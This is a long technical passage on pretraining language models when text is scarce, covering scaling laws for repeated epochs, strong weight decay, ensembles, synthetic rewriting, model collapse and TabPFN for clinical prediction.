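Small models keep improving well past the optimum. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, a model with about 7 billion parameters averaged 56.0 per cent on ten benchmarks after 140 billion tokens of unfiltered web text, and 63.3 per cent after 1.4 trillion. With text selected for its similarity to benchmark questions, it reached 62.3 per cent after only 140 billion tokens. Selection raised the score almost as much as ten times the training did, but it kept only the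 top tenth of the available text, so it saves computing rather than text. In one of the two text collections, the best share to keep grew with the computing budget, from 3 per cent at 10²⁰ operations to 30 per cent at 10²³.

Very long pretraining can lower a model's loss yet leave it worse after fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train it to follow instructions. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer and colleagues (2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about one billion parameters, that had been pretrained on 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2 per cent worse on several standard benchmarks. The researchers attribute this to parameters becoming more sensitive to later changes as pretraining continues. Both versions had thousands of tokens per parameter, so the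 result is a warning about extreme cases, not about ratios of 50 or 100.

### A budget and a safeguard

Twenty tokens per parameter is the optimal way to divide a computing budget when text is plentiful, whereas ten events per variable is the minimum for trusting an estimate from scarce data. A hospital with 1,000 deaths per predictor has no reason to add predictors, because fitting a regression takes almost no computing and the extra deaths make every coefficient more precise. But a developer who trains a model on 1,000 tokens per parameter has used nearly four times as much computing as it needed to reach the same loss.

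Having too little data per parameter also affects the two kinds of model differently. A clinical model with too few events usually performs better on its training patients than on new ones. A language model trained on one fresh token per parameter has a higher loss than the same amount of computing could have achieved, but its training loss still accurately estimates its loss on new text.

The closest equivalent of the clinical rule for language models is a less famous formula in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Kaplan's team estimated how much text a model needs if it trains almost to convergence on a limited data set and must avoid noticeable overfitting:

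U ≥ 5,000 × N^0.74

where U is the number of unique tokens. This gives about 23 tokens per parameter for a model with one billion parameters, but only about 4 for a model with one trillion. Unlike the clinical ratio, it falls as the model grows. The trillion-parameter figure is a long extrapolation from models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, and Kaplan's team had not tuned the regularisation, which might lower the requirement further. They also noted that meeting this minimum is not usually the most efficient way to use computing.

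A developer who runs short of text therefore has no reason to hold the ratio at 20, even though a data-wall forecast may use that number to estimate demand for text from computing. The developer can accept a lower ratio, with the modest penalty shown above, or reuse text. The sweeps provide little evidence about reuse because their text was always fresh. In them, D counted both the tokens processed and the unique tokens, so the term B/D^b combines the benefits of more training and more text.

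## Experiments that repeat the same text

A developer who runs short of text can train on the same text again. After R epochs over U unique tokens, the model has processed D = R × U tokens. Each extra epoch trains the model further, but also gives it another chance to memorise passages instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text. The balance between these effects depends on the size of the model, the amount of text and the regularisation.

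### The four-epoch rule

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 8.7 billion parameters. In one set of runs, they kept the model and the number of processed tokens fixed, but drew the tokens from smaller and smaller pools of text. For their largest model, held-out loss was only 0.5 per cent higher after four passes over 44 billion tokens than after one pass over 178 billion. With a smaller model, scores on 19 language tasks hardly changed up to about four passes and then started to drop.

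To predict such results, Muennighoff's team replaced D in the single-pass scaling law with an effective amount of data:

D′ = U × (1 + h × (1 − e^(−(R−1)/h)))

The constant h sets how quickly repeated tokens lose their value, and the best fit was about 15. By this formula, training for four epochs is equivalent to training once on 3.7 times as much unique text, and 16 epochs are equivalent to 10.5 times as much. However long training continues, the equivalent amount cannot exceed 16 times the unique text.

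The loss predicted by the formula can level off but never rise, so the formula cannot represent overfitting. Held-out loss did rise in some real runs, including partway through one that lasted 44 epochs. Muennighoff and colleagues expected suitable regularisation to prevent this, so they left it out of the formula. The figure of four epochs then became a rule of thumb itself.

They also found that replacing up to half of the natural-language tokens with Python code did not lower the average score on natural-language tasks. They estimated that doubling the data with code and then training for four epochs would be about as good as having eight times as much text.

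### A penalty for parameters per unique token

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, gave repeated tokens their full value and added a separate penalty for overfitting. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 epochs. They fitted the single-pass law to the one-epoch runs, used it to predict the other runs as if every token had been fresh, and measured how far the real loss exceeded the prediction. The excess grew faster than the number of repeats, and it was larger for bigger models and smaller collections of text. Their simplest formula is

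L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b + P × (R − 1) × N/U

where P is a constant fitted to the runs. Another epoch lowers the term B/D^b and raises the penalty, so the loss can fall and then rise. With a single epoch the penalty is zero, however many parameters the model has.

The factor (R − 1) × N/U is the number of extra epochs divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter. A model with one billion parameters that reads 10 billion tokens four times has a factor of 0.3. If it reads one billion tokens four times, the factor is 3 and the penalty is ten times as large.

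Lovelace and colleagues compared a version of this formula with extra exponents to its two predecessors. They used each formula to predict the best model size and number of epochs for 500 million unique tokens and a budget of 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, then trained all three models.

| Formula | Parameters | Epochs | Processed tokens per parameter | Unique tokens per parameter | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
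| Single-pass law | 700 million | 10 | 7.1 | 0.71 | 20.4 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 3.7 | 0.53 | 19.3 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 17.7 |

Of the three models, the best had the fewest tokens per parameter and the worst had the most, whether one counts processed or unique tokens. The results at two smaller budgets also favored fewer tokens per parameter.

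Repetition clearly hurt the smallest of the three models. A model with 700 million parameters reached a perplexity of 18.5 when trained for five epochs. Another of the same size, trained for ten epochs with twice as much computing, reached a worse perplexity of 20.4.

Muennighoff's team had recommended the opposite, putting most extra computing into more epochs rather than more parameters. Lovelace's team traced the disagreement to the older formula's single-pass constants, which came from Hoffmann's runs. Those constants explained only 71 per cent of the variation in Muennighoff's own one-epoch runs, and refitting them raised this to 99 per cent. With the refitted constants, the older formula no longer predicted sharply diminishing returns from extra parameters, and the two analyses agreed.

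### What repetition costs

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the cost more directly. They trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters for up to 16 epochs. For each one, they trained a second model of the same size on the same number of tokens, all of them fresh. The difference in held-out loss followed a simple formula:

excess loss = 0.0203 × z^1.07, where z = (R − 1) × N/U

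This z is the factor in Lovelace's penalty, with N counting every parameter, including the embedding table. The formula gives the excess in bits per byte, which is the loss converted to base 2 and divided by the average token length in bytes. It explains 96 per cent of the variation across the measurable cases without a separate term for model size. The exponent is close to 1, so doubling z slightly more than doubles the excess.

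The table applies the formula to a few cases.

| Unique tokens per parameter | Excess loss after 4 epochs | Excess loss after 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.003 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 0.012 | 0.029 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.078 |
| 1 | 0.066 | 0.16 |

The value for four epochs at one token per parameter lies just outside the range that Chai and Xiong tested. With tokens of about four bytes, 0.006 bits per byte adds about 0.016 to the loss per token. An increase of 0.16 bits per byte adds about 0.45, nearly three times the amount by which unlimited parameters and text would lower Chinchilla's predicted loss.

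The number of parameters per unique token therefore does matter when a developer repeats text. Excess loss rises gradually with this ratio, with no threshold at ten tokens per parameter or at one. The number of repeats multiplies the ratio, so having few unique tokens per parameter adds no excess loss in a single pass, a little in two epochs and a lot in sixteen.

Chai and Xiong also expressed the results as the value of a repeated token. Suppose that four epochs over 1 billion tokens produce the same loss as one epoch over 3.4 billion. The 3 billion repeated tokens reduced the loss as much as 2.4 billion fresh ones would have, so each was worth 0.8 of a fresh token. In their experiments, each token in a second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. After eight epochs, the average value of the repeated tokens was about 0.65 for models that processed 300 tokens per parameter in total,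 and zero or negative for models that processed five tokens per parameter.

A negative value means that the model would have performed better if training had stopped after one epoch. The value was negative in about a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could compare with a one-epoch run. A formula that only discounts repeated tokens cannot describe these runs.

### Why larger models usually need fewer epochs

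If the text is fixed, a larger model has a higher z, so the penalty builds up after fewer epochs. Chai and Xiong trained models of eight sizes on the same 1 billion tokens, and the best number of epochs fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to about 4 at 2 billion. When they instead gave every model 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, the best number on web text stayed at about 4 for models from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. The four-epoch rule is therefore reasonable for a particular ratio of text to parameters and a particular way of training, but it can be wrong by a factor of several elsewhere.

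Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, found that developers who choose the number of epochs using small models can pick too many for a larger one. They repeated a pool of 100 million specialised tokens and mixed in generic web text, which made up a fifth of each run. On mathematical text, 16 passes over the pool beat 8 for a model with 50 million parameters. At 520 million parameters, 8 passes beat 16 in all twelve paired runs, by about 0.5 in loss, with half the training tokens. On medical and legal text, reusing the best count from an 80-million-parameter model at 520 million parameters would have raised the loss by 0.85 and 2.5 respectively.

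They found a method that takes less compute than testing every count on the large model. For each count, they fitted the trend in excess loss across three small model sizes and extended it to the larger one. They then kept the three most promising counts. On the medical and legal text, these included the best of the seven counts they had originally chosen to test, at both 200 million and 520 million parameters.

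Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, observed the same effect of model size. On 100 million tokens, the best stopping point fell from 21 epochs for their smallest model to 6 for their largest. But with the model fixed, the best stopping point also fell, from 14 epochs to 9, when they increased the text from 10 million to 100 million tokens. This contradicts the z formula, under which more text should allow more epochs.

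Yang's team chose the best number of epochs from checkpoints along one long run with a constant learning rate, whereas Chai and Xiong trained a separate model for each number of epochs and lowered the learning rate to suit each run's length. Chai and Xiong warn that comparing intermediate checkpoints can give the wrong ranking, so their result is probably the better guide.

### Much stronger weight decay

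The experiments described so far mostly used ordinary weight decay or none. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how a developer should train a model with only 200 million tokens but as much computing as necessary. They began with the usual weight decay of 0.1 and tuned the number of epochs for each model size. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, and a tenfold increase in parameters improved the loss by less than 0.1.

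They then tuned the weight decay. The best setting rose with model size, from 0.8 at 150 million parameters to 3.2 at 600 million and 1.4 billion, which is over 30 times the usual value. With these settings, every increase in size lowered the loss on new text, even though the largest model had 0.14 unique tokens per parameter. By Morris's estimate of storage capacity, about 190 million parameters would be enough to memorise the whole training text, so the largest model had room to store it seven times over.

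This agrees with the result for linear regression, where a well-chosen penalty removes the peak and larger models are never worse. It also directly tests the claim that a model needs some minimum of data per parameter. The larger model had one-seventieth of the data that the rule of ten calls for, yet it was no worse than the smaller one once the researchers had tuned its training.

The gains from size do run out, however. Kim and colleagues fitted the loss with the formula

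L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is in billions of parameters. A model with 1.4 billion parameters is already within about 0.04 of the limit of 3.43, and enlarging it can only remove that last 0.04. For comparison, their best model without the stronger weight decay had a loss of 3.75.

Lovelace's penalty helps to explain the result. Raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the constant P by about 70 per cent, so each repeat did much less damage. It also raised the loss in the first epoch at every computing budget the team examined, so strong weight decay helps only when a developer has enough computing to repeat the text many times or to train a very large model on it. With 250 million unique tokens, strong weight decay broke even at about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. At roughly three times that budget, it gave a perplexity of 20.3, against 23.1 for the usual setting.

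Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) also tuned regularisation for every model in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*. They trained five sizes of model, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, each on four amounts of text, from 100 million to 400 million tokens. The single-pass law has separate terms for parameters and text, so cutting the text from 400 million tokens to 100 million should raise the loss by the same amount for every model. In Xu's experiments, the loss rose more for the larger models.

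The likely reason is that a small model cannot make full use of 100 million tokens, so it gains little from 400 million, while a large model can use the extra text. A shortage of text can therefore lower a large model's performance more than a small one's, even when regularisation has dealt with overfitting and the large model still performs better.

To describe this, Xu and colleagues put both shortages inside one term:

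L = E + (A/N^r + B/U^(r/(1+a)))^(a/r)

where A, B, E, a and r are fitted constants. Whichever shortage is larger dominates the sum in brackets, and relieving the other one then does little. They fitted the formula to the three smaller amounts of text and predicted the losses at 400 million tokens with a typical error of 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the single-pass law. For a model of unlimited size, their fit implies that doubling the text from 200 million to 400 million tokens would lower the loss by about 0.23. That is far more than the 0.04 that Kim's 1.4-billion-parameter model could gain from unlimited growth.

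Other forms of regularisation give a small further gain. Xu's team had their models predict each passage twice, once from the normal text and once with random words hidden from the input, which makes it harder to rely on memorised details. When added to strong weight decay, this lowered the loss by about 0.03 at 1.4 billion parameters, roughly the same gain as training on 1.3 times as much text. The method needs a second calculation at every training step.

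### Averaging several models

A developer with spare computing power can also build an ensemble by training several models on the same text, each from different random starting values, and averaging their scores for every candidate next token. In Kim's experiments, one model with 300 million parameters had a loss of 3.57, and an ensemble of eight such models had a loss of 3.32. An ensemble of three was enough to beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

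Kim's team compared recipes by estimating how much text the usual recipe would need to match each one's loss. All results below use 200 million unique tokens.

| Recipe | Text the usual recipe would need | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One model of 1.4 billion parameters, strong weight decay | 418 million tokens | 2.09 |
| One model of unlimited size (extrapolated) | 458 million tokens | 2.29 |
| Five models of 1.4 billion parameters | 750 million tokens | 3.75 |
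| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size (extrapolated) | 1.03 billion tokens | 5.17 |

The ratio of 5.17 in Kim and colleagues' summary is the end point of a series of fitted curves. The best result from models they actually trained is 3.75. Similar estimates with up to 1.6 billion tokens gave about the same advantage over the usual recipe.

Yang's team offer a theory of why ensembles help. They analysed a simplified model, a regression on random features, as it repeatedly passes over the same examples. Its error has two parts. One comes from the training text itself and is common to every model trained on it. The other depends on the random choices made for each model. If a single model has error S, and the part common to all of them is C, an ensemble of k models has error

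C + (S − C)/k

For example, if S = 10 and C = 4, one model has an error of 10 and an ensemble of four has an error of 5.5. In the theory, when the number of parameters equals the number of examples, C stays bounded during long training while S grows with the square root of the training time. The late rise in error therefore comes entirely from the part that averaging reduces, so an ensemble can train longer before its loss starts to rise.

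Their language models behaved similarly. Four models of 85 million parameters beat a single model of 340 million by 0.16 with the same training computation. The best number of epochs increased with the size of the ensemble, by a fitted factor of about 1.5 for four models. Kim's team likewise found that the members of a large ensemble should train for about twice as many epochs as a single model, with half the weight decay. Each member then overfits more, but in a different way from the others.

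The theory does not prove that language models overfit for this reason. Yang and colleagues note that they have not yet related the features and examples in their regression to the parameters and tokens of a language model. The late growth in the theory is also specific to a model with as many parameters as examples, where the test error of linear regression peaks. If the two numbers differ, the growth stops.

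Larger ensembles can gain more from even less text. The NanoGPT Slowrun benchmark fixes the text at 100 million tokens and does not limit computing. On this benchmark, after 256 epochs of training, the eight-model baseline ensemble in *q0* (2026) did as well as a simple reference recipe would with about 10 times as much text. Combining weighted snapshots of models raised this to about 12 times for the same amount of training. These ratios depend on how weak the reference recipe is, so they are not comparable with Kim's.

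Running an ensemble takes as much compute as running all its members. To avoid this, Kim's team had an ensemble of eight models generate text, then trained one new model of 300 million parameters on a mixture of that text and the original. The new model reached a loss of 3.36, which kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's advantage over a single model.

Ensembles also helped with a larger model and a more practical task. Kim and colleagues took Llama 3.2, an already trained model with 3 billion parameters, and trained it further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight versions, each trained for several epochs, averaged 40.6 per cent across three mathematics tests. A model trained once on 73 billion tokens of such text scored 39.2. The comparison slightly favours repetition and ensembling because Kim's team also switched to smaller training batches, which alone accounted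 for about 4 of the 10 points gained over ordinary training on the 4 billion tokens. Strong weight decay did not help here, which suggests that its benefit depends on training a model from scratch.

### Where larger models stop helping

Chai and Xiong concluded that a fixed collection of text limits the useful size of a model. They predicted the lowest loss on 500 million tokens at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs, and on 1 billion tokens at 297 million parameters and 5.6 epochs. Both are about three unique tokens per parameter. Within the range they tested, using more compute beyond these points raised the predicted loss, whether it went into parameters or epochs.

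Three tokens per parameter does not hold as a rule of thumb across experiments. Kim's models kept improving down to 0.14 unique tokens per parameter. Much of the difference comes from regularisation, since Chai and Xiong used no weight decay. They acknowledge that strong weight decay and ensembles can let the loss keep falling as models grow.

Regularisation does not explain everything. Lovelace's best model in the test above had 0.23 unique tokens per parameter and only the usual weight decay, which worked because it trained on the text just three times. Chai and Xiong's prediction covers only models that process at least five tokens per parameter, so it excludes a very large model trained briefly. In Kim's experiments with the usual weight decay, the turning point was between 600 million and 1.4 billion parameters, or 0.33 and 0.14 tokens per parameter.

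The ratio at which a larger model stops helping therefore varies by a factor of 20 or more with the training recipe, much as the peak in Nakkiran's image classifiers moved with training time and label noise. A ratio measured with one recipe is a poor guide to the limit for another.

Kim's team estimated that unlimited text would lower the loss to about 1.9 with any of the training recipes they used. With 200 million tokens, even an infinitely large ensemble of infinitely large models would have a loss of 3.17. Better training can make up for some of the missing text, but by this estimate most of the remaining reduction in loss would require new text.

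### Which text to repeat, and in what order

The same number of repeats can raise the loss by very different amounts. Chai and Xiong compared reading the whole collection once per epoch with reading each part several times in a row before moving on. Reading parts several times in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, nearly three times the largest figure in the table above. Shuffling the order of the parts within each epoch made almost no difference.

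Predictable text can be repeated fewer times before loss starts to rise. Chai and Xiong used a model with 59 million parameters and 200 million tokens from each of seven sources. After 16 epochs, loss on computer code was 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, while loss on books had not risen. A developer short of code therefore has less to gain from repeating it than one short of prose.

Repeating a small part of the text many times harms a model more than the repeats' share of the training would suggest. In the experiment by Chudnovsky and colleagues, repeats took up a tenth of the training. In the worst case, the 344-million-parameter model was no better than one trained without repeats using 67 per cent of the computing. Accidental duplicates in web text can do the same kind of damage, so removing them is useful even to a developer who plans to repeat the whole collection.

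### Extending the results to frontier models

These experiments are much smaller than the training runs of frontier models, which use trillions of tokens. Muennighoff's largest model had 8.7 billion parameters, most of the others had only one or two billion, and the models that Kim, Xu and Yang trained from scratch used at most 1.6 billion unique tokens. The studies disagree about how the value of repetition changes as training scales up.

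Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, found that repeated tokens lose value both as models grow and as they get more unique text per parameter. They trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters and used a formula like Muennighoff's, but let the ceiling on the value of repetition vary. At 20 unique tokens per parameter, their fitted constants imply that unlimited repetition makes text worth at most about 3 times its original amount to a model with 3 billion parameters, and about 1.2 times to a model with a trillion. They conclude that the four-epoch rule applies only to medium-sized models trained on close to 20 unique tokens per parameter.

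Chai and Xiong dispute part of this. In their measurements, repeated tokens gained value as the training budget per parameter grew, and model size made little difference. They attribute the disagreement to the method Qin's team used, which inferred the value of a token by working backwards from a fitted formula. Where the loss curve is nearly flat, an error of a few thousandths in the loss greatly changes the result. When Chai and Xiong worked backwards from a formula on their own runs, they found no consistent trend. Their direct measurements are more reliable, but they cover only a 16-fold range of model sizes, up to 361 million parameters.

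Even Chai and Xiong's formula suggests that repetition would help a frontier model less than a smaller one. At a fixed ratio of unique tokens to parameters, the loss added by repeating text instead of using fresh text stays the same as the model grows, while the reduction in loss from more fresh text shrinks. For a model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion unique tokens, Besiroglu's constants for the single-pass law imply that processing 80 trillion fresh tokens instead of 20 trillion would lower the loss by about 0.011. Four epochs over the 20 trillion would give up about 0.007 of that reduction, by the formula for z, leaving roughly a third. If strong weight decay cut that 0.007 by 70 per cent, as it cut the loss added by repetition in Lovelace's small models, about four fifths of the reduction would remain, minus whatever the stronger setting added to the loss in the first epoch.

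## Experiments with synthetic data

A developer who runs out of fresh text can have a model write more, but this makes it harder to say what counts as a data point. If a model rewrites one web page in ten ways, the developer has eleven documents that all describe the same facts. If each counted in full, the developer could meet any ratio of tokens to parameters by running the model to generate more text.

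### What a rewrite can add

A model can rewrite a page as an encyclopedia entry, a table of dates or a set of questions and answers. If the page says that a bridge opened in 1931 when it opened in 1932, every version will repeat the mistake. More generally, the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that text a model produces only from some source cannot contain more information about the world than the source does.

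In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) note that people often cite the inequality to argue that a model cannot benefit from text written by another model trained on the same data. But the inequality limits only how much information the text contains, and a model learns just part of that information. A model that meets the date once, in a paragraph about something else, may never connect it with the bridge. A question-and-answer version makes the model predict the date straight after the bridge's name. Kim and colleagues compare rewriting to blurring photographs, which adds no information about the objects in them but helps image classifiers at almost every scale.

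*Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on synthetic questions and documents based on the long texts in QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark. The model's scores kept rising up to 700 million synthetic tokens and ended 4.4 per cent higher, in relative terms, than those of a system that looks up relevant passages before answering.

Rewrites often add outside information as well. Most studies use a rewriter trained on far more text than the study's dataset contains, so it can supply facts that a page leaves out and that are new to the model in training. A frontier developer has no model with broader knowledge to use as a rewriter, so results obtained with a strong outside rewriter may not carry over.

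### What a checker adds

A proof verifier, a software test suite or the rules of a game can supply information that a model's training text lacks. Suppose a model writes 1,000 proofs and 100 of them are valid. A new model trained on all 1,000 would learn from nine bad proofs for every good one, but a verifier would keep only the good ones. Each acceptance provides about 3.3 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of ten), which come from the rules of logic. A perfect reasoner would gain nothing from the verifier, because validity follows from the axioms, but a model that is wrong nine times in ten gains a lot.

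*Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) argues that this kind of selection lets developers keep scaling with synthetic data, and analyses the conditions under which it works. The method is limited by what can be checked automatically. A faulty program can still pass its tests, and no software can verify when a bridge opened. Checked data can therefore relieve a shortage of mathematics or code much more easily than a shortage of history or medicine.

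### A network trained on invented tables

Synthetic data can also encode assumptions. TabPFN, described in *Nature* in 2025, is a neural network with millions of parameters that predicts outcomes from small tables such as hospital records. Its developers trained it only on synthetic tables.

A program generates each table by picking a random rule that links the columns to an outcome, producing rows from that rule with some noise, and hiding the outcome in some of the rows. The network learns to predict the hidden outcomes from the visible rows. After training on a great many tables, its parameters stay fixed. A hospital can then input its past records along with a new patient's details, and the network estimates that patient's risk.

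The network's parameters are therefore not fitted to the hospital's patient data. The rule of ten events per parameter would require tens of millions of deaths, but it doesn't sensibly apply here because the network has already been fitted to the invented tables. Those tables supply a prior (the "P" in TabPFN), which is a set of beliefs about how common and how strong real effects tend to be.

The Tuesday example shows the effect of a prior. Six of 30 Tuesday patients died, against 14 of the other 170. Suppose that one in twenty such columns in the invented tables affects the outcome, and that any effect is as large as the one in the records, 20 per cent against 8. The records are about five times as likely if Tuesday matters as if it does not. Weighing the two cases gives a risk of 12 per cent for Tuesday patients. Ordinary regression gave 20 per cent, and the true risk was 10. If half of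 the invented columns affected the outcome, the same records would give 18 per cent, so the accuracy of the prediction depends on how well the invented tables match the hospital.

Comparisons with logistic regression on clinical data mostly favour TabPFN, by widely varying margins. In *Prediction of cognitive impairment in Parkinson's disease using TabPFN*, TabPFN had an AUC of 0.822, against 0.728 for logistic regression with the same ten predictors. The researchers caution that the sample was small. They also filled gaps in the records with averages for the regression, which may have worsened its performance. In *Utilizing prior-data-fitted networks and in-context learning*, a study of brain haemorrhage after stroke treatment, the AUCs on outside patients were 0.955 and 0.949, a difference that could be due to chance.

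TabPFN's predicted risks were sometimes more accurate too. *Systematic evaluation of machine learning models for clinical risk prediction* uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. On one hospital data set, TabPFN scored 0.124 and logistic regression 0.134. *Development and external validation of an interpretable early prediction model*, on acute kidney injury, also reports that TabPFN ranked held-out patients best and gave well-calibrated risks, and that linear models did worse.

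The main worry is performance at other hospitals, because the network cannot learn from synthetic tables how two hospitals differ. In *Prognostic prediction of pulmonary neuroendocrine carcinoma using a transformer-based artificial intelligence model*, predicted risks deviated noticeably from observed ones at a second centre, where logistic regression was also the best predictor of five-year disease-free survival. *Screening for Cough Variant Asthma Using the TabPFN Model* reports an AUC of 0.964 on internal test patients, 0.925 on later patients and 0.858 at another hospital.

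The developers' own reports, *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) and *TabPFN-3* (2026), list dozens of successful medical uses, often with very little data. Researchers seldom publish a new method that lost to an old one, so such lists overstate the typical gain. A regression with well-chosen shrinkage would also be harder to beat than a plain one, since shrinkage alone removes much of the error at low EPV. A simulation like van Smeden's, with the number of events varied step by step, would show how few events TabPFN can work with, which a handful of studies at one sample size each cannot.

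### Training on a predecessor's output

The main objection to synthetic text is model collapse, in which performance declines as each generation of models trains on the output of earlier ones. Shumailov and colleagues made the idea famous in 2024. According to *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025), their experiments ran for five to ten generations, each trained entirely on the previous one's output, and rare kinds of content disappeared.

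A toy example shows why this happens. Suppose the "model" is an estimate of a quantity's average, made from n measurements with variance σ². Its expected squared error is σ²/n. The next model is estimated from n synthetic measurements drawn from the first, so its error includes the first model's error plus a new one. After t generations, the expected squared error is t × σ²/n, which grows without limit.

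Extreme values also disappear. A standard estimate of the variance from n measurements is on average 1 − 1/n times the true value, and the shortfall compounds when each generation is fitted to data produced by the last. With 100 measurements per generation, the synthetic data lose on average about 40 per cent of their variance after 50 generations.

Now let each generation keep all the earlier data, real and synthetic, and add a new batch of n. The second generation's pool contains two batches, so the new batch's error counts for only half. In the third generation it counts for a third. The expected squared error becomes

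σ²/n × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …)

which never exceeds 1.64 × σ²/n. After ten generations it is 1.55 × σ²/n, compared with 10 × σ²/n when each generation replaces its data.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) made this reply to Shumailov in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* and supported it with experiments. Collapse did not occur when synthetic data accumulated alongside the real data. Theorists have since proved that mixing in real data mitigates collapse for many methods. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) lists linear models, kernel methods and softmax classifiers, among others.

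Later theory has also qualified the reply. In the toy example, accumulation still leaves the error up to 64 per cent higher than training on the real data alone. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) raises the same concern about accumulating too much synthetic data. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) points out that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain regularity conditions. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) derives a larger requirement for human data than earlier work implied, and cites evidence that small, fixed proportions are not enough.

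Most of these results concern simple statistical models over many generations, and there is little evidence for language models between the extremes. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* covers one to three rounds with up to half the training data synthetic, and finds that performance held up when 10 to 20 per cent was synthetic. Developers have no reason to delete their human text, so they are unlikely to follow Shumailov's design. A more realistic risk is that they can no longer tell which web pages people wrote. Roberts and colleagues, in their 2026 experiments on rewriting (described below), discarded every web page dated 2023 or later to keep machine-written text out of their "natural" data.

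### Mixing rewritten and natural text

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) tested a single round of training on synthetic data at a larger scale, with about 600 models of up to 3 billion parameters and up to 200 billion training tokens. Some models were trained only on web text, some only on synthetic text, and others on a mixture. A model with 7 billion parameters generated the synthetic text, either by rephrasing web pages or by writing "textbooks" from outlines.

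Rephrased text alone was no better than web text, and textbooks alone were clearly worse. But a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same held-out loss 5 to 10 times faster at the larger data sizes. A finer search with about 400 more models put the best share of encyclopedia-style rephrasing near 30 per cent. The best share of textbooks was often below 5 per cent in small runs and rose with scale.

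Dohmatob and colleagues reported in 2024 that even 1 per cent of synthetic data could cause collapse in a small model trained on children's stories. Kang's team found no such damage from one round of rephrased text, though some of the textbook results resembled collapse. Their web text was unfiltered, so part of the benefit of rephrasing probably came from cleaning up the text.

*BeyondWeb* (2025), by the data-curation company DatologyAI, reports larger gains on benchmarks. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 180 billion tokens, 40 per cent of them synthetic, averaged 63.7 per cent on 14 tests. The same model trained on web text alone averaged 56.6 per cent, a score the model trained on the mixture matched after 23.2 billion tokens.

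The company also tried to test whether synthetic text can get past a data wall, using models of about 1 billion parameters that each processed 20 billion tokens.

| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| 10 billion web tokens, read twice | 45.5% |
| 20 billion web tokens, read once | 46.2% |
| 10 billion web tokens plus 10 billion that a model wrote as continuations | 46.2% |
| 10 billion web tokens plus 10 billion from BeyondWeb | 50.4% |

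By Chai and Xiong's formula, reading ten tokens per parameter twice raises the loss by only about 0.002 bits per byte, so this experiment had little data shortage to overcome. The 50.4 per cent therefore shows that BeyondWeb's text suited the tests better than web text did. Better source text may explain part of the lead, since *BeyondWeb* describes the data as rewritten from a high-quality subset of another web collection. The company sells this kind of curation, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

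In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, ran a more open comparison and released their data and prompts. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, usually half synthetic, and averaged the scores on 12 benchmarks. Models trained on the best collection of ordinary web text scored 13.8. Models trained on 10 to 90 per cent synthetic data all scored higher, with a peak of 16.8 at 60 to 80 per cent.

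The best results still required natural text. Training on pages rewritten as tutorials gave 14.3 when they were mixed with web text but 12.3 when they were used alone. The synthetic formats also did much better on reading comprehension but worse on common-sense tests. Niklaus and colleagues caution that some of the gain may come from the synthetic text matching the format of the benchmarks.

In one experiment, they replaced half of a high-quality web collection with rewrites of low-quality pages, and the score rose from 11.8 to 13.0. Pages that a developer would normally throw away can therefore become useful training text, so an estimate of the text supply that counts only good pages may be too low.

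Beyond a fairly small size, larger rewriters helped little or not at all. In Niklaus's experiments, a generator with 1 billion parameters produced better training text than one with 27 billion (15.3 against 14.8). Kang's team found no benefit beyond 8 billion, and *BeyondWeb* reports only a small one beyond 3 billion. This suggests that the gains did not come mainly from the rewriter's knowledge. Variety seems to matter more. One generator began 7,619 of 10,000 maths problems with the same word, and its text was less useful than that of a messier generator whose solutions were often incomplete.

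### Paying for the rewriting

All of these comparisons match the number of training tokens and ignore the computation spent on writing them. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, charge for it. Each rewritten token takes about 4 operations per parameter of the rewriter, 2 to read the source and 2 to write the new version. Added to the usual cost of training, this gives

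C = 6 × N × D + 4 × M × R × D

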